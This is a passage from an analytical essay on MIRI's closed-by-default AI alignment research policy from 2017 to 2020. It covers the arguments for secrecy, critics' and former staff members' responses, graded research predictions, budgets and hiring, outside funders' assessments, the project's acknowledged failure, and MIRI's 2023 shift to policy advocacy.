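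This explains why MIRI wanted an alternative, but not how the alternative would be ready in time. If AGI was near, MIRI had to finish some very basic research and then persuade the leading developers to change course, all while giving up most of its outreach and publication. Soares wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the potential impact of MIRI's work would come from its "direct applicability to deep-learning-based systems", but also that MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks. By MIRI's own account, then, its new research would be least useful in the scenarios it had grown more worried about.

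Short timelines can weaken the case for secrecy. Soares granted that leaks matter less if AGI is close, because theoretical insights would have little time to influence capabilities. But he said that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and that he did not want to commit to a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

That reply holds for plausible numbers. Suppose publishing does one unit of good if AGI is near and two units of net harm if it is far off. Publishing is then worthwhile only if *p*, the probability that AGI is near, is greater than 2(1 − *p*), which means above two-thirds. A group whose estimate rises from 30% to 40% should still keep its results private, though it has slightly less reason to.

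Short timelines strengthen the case for secrecy mainly by making faster research more valuable, assuming researchers do think faster in private. The risk of leaks matters most as a reason for secrecy if AGI is far off. MIRI's arguments about leaks were better than its evidence that secrecy speeds up research.

### Reactions outside MIRI

In the comments under Bensinger's link, Ben Pace called the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a research field, but thought it sensible for a group that only wanted to make research progress. Pace quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that working alone for three years in the 1940s had given him confidence in his own approach. A user called Davidmanheim said the problem of researchers censoring their own thoughts was familiar from biosecurity, where publicly discussing how to prevent an attack could give someone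 the idea for one.

Other commenters pointed to people who would lose out under the policy. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects on the world, feared duplicating work that MIRI had done in private. John Maxwell answered that some duplication is useful, citing an account of NASA having three teams write the same software separately because they were unlikely to make the same mistake. But duplication helps in this way only if someone eventually compares the results, which MIRI's policy would delay.

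Donald Hobson expected AGI to be far enough away that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. He thought some of them would learn the subject from MIRI's publications, and would read even rough notes if MIRI posted them once it was sure they were safe. This objection to nondisclosure is strongest if timelines are long, which is also when MIRI's worry about leaks is strongest.

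The policy allowed exceptions. A researcher who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI agreed with MIRI to keep their own alignment research public by default.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (October 2021) that many researchers there had secret projects she learned almost nothing about. MIRI told staff not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Staff were to talk instead to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also recalled that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that open discussion could bring it closer.

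In *Occupational Infohazards*, a follow-up that December, Taylor named Soares as the executive. She thought MIRI had put secrecy ahead of making research progress at a decent pace, and that this was self-defeating if it wanted safety research to outpace capabilities. She also argued that MIRI had kept secret the information people would need to judge whether the secrecy was necessary.

Soares replied to the October account that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he recognised some of the conversations and felt misunderstood. He said the two of them had regularly miscommunicated before she left. On the rule, he remembered that various researchers had wanted to do closed research and had argued at length about what should be private, including the names of those taking part. He had told them to come to him if they were having trouble, partly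 to get them back to work. Taylor maintained that she had heard the rule from above at a meeting. She had complained about it and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards.

In both accounts, MIRI's secrecy applied between colleagues and Soares acted as a go-between. The accounts differ on who wanted the rule and how strict it was. Taylor's recollections concern 2017, so they are evidence about the temporary arrangement and not about how the formal policy worked after November 2018.

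Another commenter pointed out that military contractors routinely keep projects secret from colleagues who don't need to know about them. Taylor answered that MIRI's rule protected very little, since it hid only who was working on something secret. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying what it was. That seems right, unless a project's existence would itself reveal something.

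### What MIRI said in 2025

By 2025 MIRI had shifted its main effort from technical research to warning the public and policymakers, and that year it held its first fundraiser in six years. In the online discussion, a commenter who understood that MIRI withheld most of its work as too dangerous to share asked for a concrete list of its recent outputs and budgets. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that people might be slightly overestimating this. He said MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research years earlier for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligent AI, but its reason for not publishing exhaustive lists of its work and spending was that it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without having to justify each one.

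Sabien gave only one of the reasons from 2018 and left out the hope that privacy would speed up research, perhaps because the private research had largely failed by 2020. The commenter thought withholding so much was a poor way to raise substantial money from the public, an objection similar to the fourth drawback on Soares's list.

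## What the new research and the expansion produced

MIRI kept its new research private, but it continued to report on its public research, spending and hiring. In later annual reviews, it compared the results with its predictions.

### Grading the public research

On 21 March, Soares recorded his research predictions for 2017 on a scale where 1 meant "limited" progress, 3 "modest" and 5 "sizable". MIRI explained that each score reflects the largest technical result in a category, so ten modest results in decision theory would score 3, the same as one modest result.

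Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, reorganised the categories during the year. Naturalized induction, which concerns how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains it, became "embedded world-models". Vingean reflection, which concerns how an agent can trust a more capable successor, became part of "robust delegation". MIRI (2019) used the new categories again when it graded its progress in 2018.

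| Category (2017 post's name) | 2017 predicted | 2017 scored | 2018 predicted | 2018 scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models (naturalized induction) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation (Vingean reflection) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment (new) | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Other | – | – | 2 | 2 |

The predictions for 2017 were exactly right in two categories and three points too low in the third. In robust delegation, MIRI reported significant progress on the "tiling problem" of how an agent can justify building a successor that reasons as it does when it can't prove that its own reasoning is sound. MIRI also counted as progress its clearer thinking about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once someone optimises for it.

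The scores show how much the year surprised MIRI, but they are weak evidence of how valuable the research was. MIRI graded its own predictions and had no outside standard for "sizable". Changing the categories can also change the odds, because a wider category is more likely to contain one big result. Robust delegation was wider than Vingean reflection, since it also included most of the AAMLS agenda. If three narrow categories each have an independent 20% chance of a surprisingly good result, a category that combines them has a 49% chance. This probably mattered little in 2017, because the tiling problem already belonged to Vingean reflection.

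MIRI's records are also inconsistent. In the April post, it gave its predictions for 2016 as 5 for naturalized induction and 1 for Vingean reflection, but in the later review it gave 3 for each of the two categories that replaced them.

In 2018, no category scored above its prediction and three scored below. Embedded world-models was one of the three because Garrabrant counted a result he thought deserved a 2 towards 2017, when MIRI's researchers found it, rather than 2018, when they wrote it up. MIRI also explained that it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected. It called the published results "interesting (though not groundbreaking)", warned that they were a poor guide to its overall progress, and made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose.

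Soares had predicted a 1 for the two areas that covered most AAMLS work, but MIRI never scored them separately, and it cut back the agenda during 2017. Within three months of saying that AGI was now likelier to resemble machine learning, MIRI announced in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that Patrick LaVictoire and Taylor, the main author of its machine learning agenda, had left. It also announced that four researchers had joined, and said its priorities had shifted to reflect these changes.

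### Money and hiring

MIRI spent slightly less than its April 2017 forecast, mainly because the researchers on AAMLS moved on. After that, it consistently spent more than planned.

| Year | Forecast | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million | just under $2.1 million |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $3.5 million, later $4.4–5.5 million | about $6 million |
| 2020 | $6.4–7.4 million | slightly above $7.4 million |

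This comes to about $19 million over four years. The total covers everything MIRI did, so it is only an upper limit on the cost of the private research.

MIRI raised $5.85 million in 2017, far more than it expected and over two and a half times as much as in 2016. About 42% of this came in cryptocurrency, near the top of a boom. An anonymous donor gave $1.01 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, and Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin, gave about $765,000. Without cryptocurrency, MIRI would still have raised about $3.4 million. In 2018 it raised another $5.1 million and spent some of the unexpected money on recruiting, higher salaries and a new office. MIRI's view of AI timelines therefore explains only part of its growth, which was also possible because some of its supporters had become rich.

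Open Philanthropy provided steadier funding. In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It later gave $7.7 million over two years, which MIRI (2020) announced as its largest grant yet. That grant and the rest of a 2019 grant covered about 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

In December 2017, MIRI set a goal of hiring around ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers. It found hiring easier for the new research than for agent foundations, which had required people whose research taste was extremely close to MIRI's. The new work gave clearer hints about what to try next, so good engineers and mathematicians could contribute without sharing that taste so closely.

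Recruiting was still slow. In 2018 MIRI ran eight workshops for computer scientists interested in AI risk, and by its next review one participant had joined full-time and four had taken internships. By December 2019 it had added eight research staff, including one on a six-month trial. A ninth was due to start in February, which would bring the research team to 20, and MIRI planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021. MIRI had nearly met its hiring goal and had more money than planned, so a lack of resources probably doesn't explain what happened next.

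### The verdicts on the private research

In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on the private research "steady and significant, in line with our high expectations", but said the work was going much more slowly than it would like, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. It was still eager to expand the team.

A year later, Soares reported that progress in 2019 had been slower than expected but felt steady. He said he felt less confused each week. For example, researchers would notice that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and hierarchies, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. But he was disappointed to have spent so much time clearing up his own confusion, and had expected more exciting results by then. He still thought they would come "reasonably soon".

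Soares's report shows how hard it is to measure deconfusion. Researchers who succeed should feel less confused, but people can also feel that way while refining a framework that doesn't work. A better test would be whether researchers could do something they couldn't do before, as they could after MIRI's earlier work on logical induction. Soares did not describe a comparable result from the private research.

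In December 2020, MIRI (2020) published Soares's conclusion that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep making it their main focus. He meant the attempt to find an alternative to gradient descent. He was unsure which of three things had gone wrong:

- MIRI had carried out the project badly.
- The problem was inherently too difficult.
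- The underlying theory was flawed.

If MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, another group might do better, but if the theory behind the research was flawed, nobody should repeat it. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and some staff tried to rescue the research. Others moved to different experiments or left. Because MIRI had kept the work private, outsiders could neither continue it nor learn which mistakes to avoid.

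Soares said that he and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research partly because progress seemed too slow, given when they expected AGI and how difficult they thought alignment was. He argued that with a deadline, it can be better to give up on slow work and look for something that has a real chance of being finished in time.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. If that chance is 5%, a project that needs ten more years has a 60% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, and one that needs thirty has a 21% chance. If it is 10%, these chances fall to 35% and 4%. Shorter timelines proportionally reduce a slow project's chances more, so someone who expects AGI soon may reasonably abandon research that someone with longer timelines would continue. MIRI's sense of urgency therefore helps explain both why it started looking for new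 directions in 2017 and why it later stopped the project.

### What continued in public

Some readers took the 2020 announcement to mean that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations. A MIRI employee corrected them, explaining that MIRI was scaling back the programme it had begun in 2017 and continuing its older agent foundations research. Most of that older research was also private by default, but MIRI published some of it throughout the period.

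In 2018, Abram Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency*, a new introduction to the problems of agent foundations. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI intern, wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) with Garrabrant and three outside collaborators. They considered how training might produce a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own, the danger that Soares had illustrated with evolution. Garrabrant thought the paper was about as important as *Embedded Agency* for explaining the main difficulties of alignment. Unlike most of MIRI's agenda, it was directly about machine learning, and it came partly from the internship programme that MIRI was expanding.

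In 2020, MIRI singled out two further pieces of public work. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" treats the boundary between an agent and its environment as a choice about how to divide up a situation, whereas standard models take it as given. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" models reasoning by an agent whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which moves probability between hypotheses as evidence comes in, can go badly wrong if every hypothesis is false. Both are frameworks for thinking about agents, and neither was close to a method for aligning an AI system.

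### How outsiders judged MIRI

Open Philanthropy could examine MIRI's older agenda because it was public. For its 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to help review five papers, and concluded that the research had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other technical work.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed the part of MIRI's agenda that sought complete, principled descriptions of how an AI system should reason. He and his colleagues had already spent over 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case for it. Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories were unsatisfactory, but he had found no case where such a description had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. He gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if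 it matured and nobody did much other alignment research. He lowered this to 10% because he thought training AI to reason in ways people approve of was more promising and would leave MIRI's approach little to add.

Dewey also thought MIRI's approach was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would probably resemble existing machine learning, as MIRI had said in April. Still, Dewey wanted someone to do the research, because few others would do it and a 10% chance of success was worth funding.

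Soares replied that small early design decisions can cause trouble for a long time. He compared them to the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later. This is a good argument for getting the basics right, but it does not show that MIRI's theories were the basics AI developers would need.

That October, Open Philanthropy increased its support anyway. It explained on its grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. It had also made several other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement. It remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but thought it had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Open Philanthropy's main new technical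 evidence was therefore logical induction, a published result that predated the private programme.

Outsiders had much less information for judging the private research. When Shlegeris took questions in November 2019, he was dividing his time about equally between technical work and recruitment, and he warned that there were many questions about the technical work he could not answer. He could give his own opinions without clearing them with MIRI, but outsiders still could not see the results.

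Ben Hoskin, who reviewed AI safety charities each year under the name Larks, wrote in the 2018 review that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year apart from a few pieces. As a donor, Hoskin could not tell whether its researchers were doing valuable secret work, had failed to produce anything, or were enjoying the idea that they had exciting secrets. Hoskin worried that funding them on trust would invite abuse, but that refusing would encourage researchers to publish dangerous ideas for money. One solution was for a major donor to read the private research and vouch for it.

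Hoskin had donated to MIRI for many years but decided that it would be wrong to do so again without disclosure, and gave the money to two other groups. Hoskin wrote this decision in a simple cipher so that readers could first reach their own conclusions. One reader replied that they had mixed feelings about the secrecy but were not worried about abuse, and that they expected MIRI to be working with more direction than a few years earlier.

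In 2019 Hoskin gave little weight to MIRI's report of slow progress, because such reports vary more with a charity's optimism than with its actual progress. Hoskin also noted that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work. When MIRI announced that the project had largely failed, Hoskin saw little reason to change opinion, having never given it much credit. Discounting such reports was sensible for a donor with many alternatives, though that donor would also have missed a success that MIRI kept secret. Hoskin reported that by the end of 2021 most of MIRI's engineers had left, but that it had about $30 million in cash and pledges after large cryptocurrency donations.

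### The turn to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, while giving smaller-scale support to agent foundations and the research it had begun in 2017. In early 2024 it announced that it had changed its strategy in 2023. Its top priority was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Communications would support this goal, and research would probably rank below both.

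MIRI's two main reasons were that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it expected. One staff member dissented, arguing that MIRI had more to offer through research in the medium to long term.

With the announcement, MIRI published much more specific timelines than it had in 2017. It had polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, using an existing public definition of AGI. Their median estimate was nine years, or about 2032, earlier than the 2035 date in the 2017 post. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.

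MIRI said that from 2017 to 2020 it had shifted its main focus to "engineering-heavy" alignment research, and repeated Soares's verdict that this had largely failed. It did not say which of his three explanations it now favoured. The agent foundations team lasted a few months longer. In August 2024, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated it as part of the change in strategy, and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.
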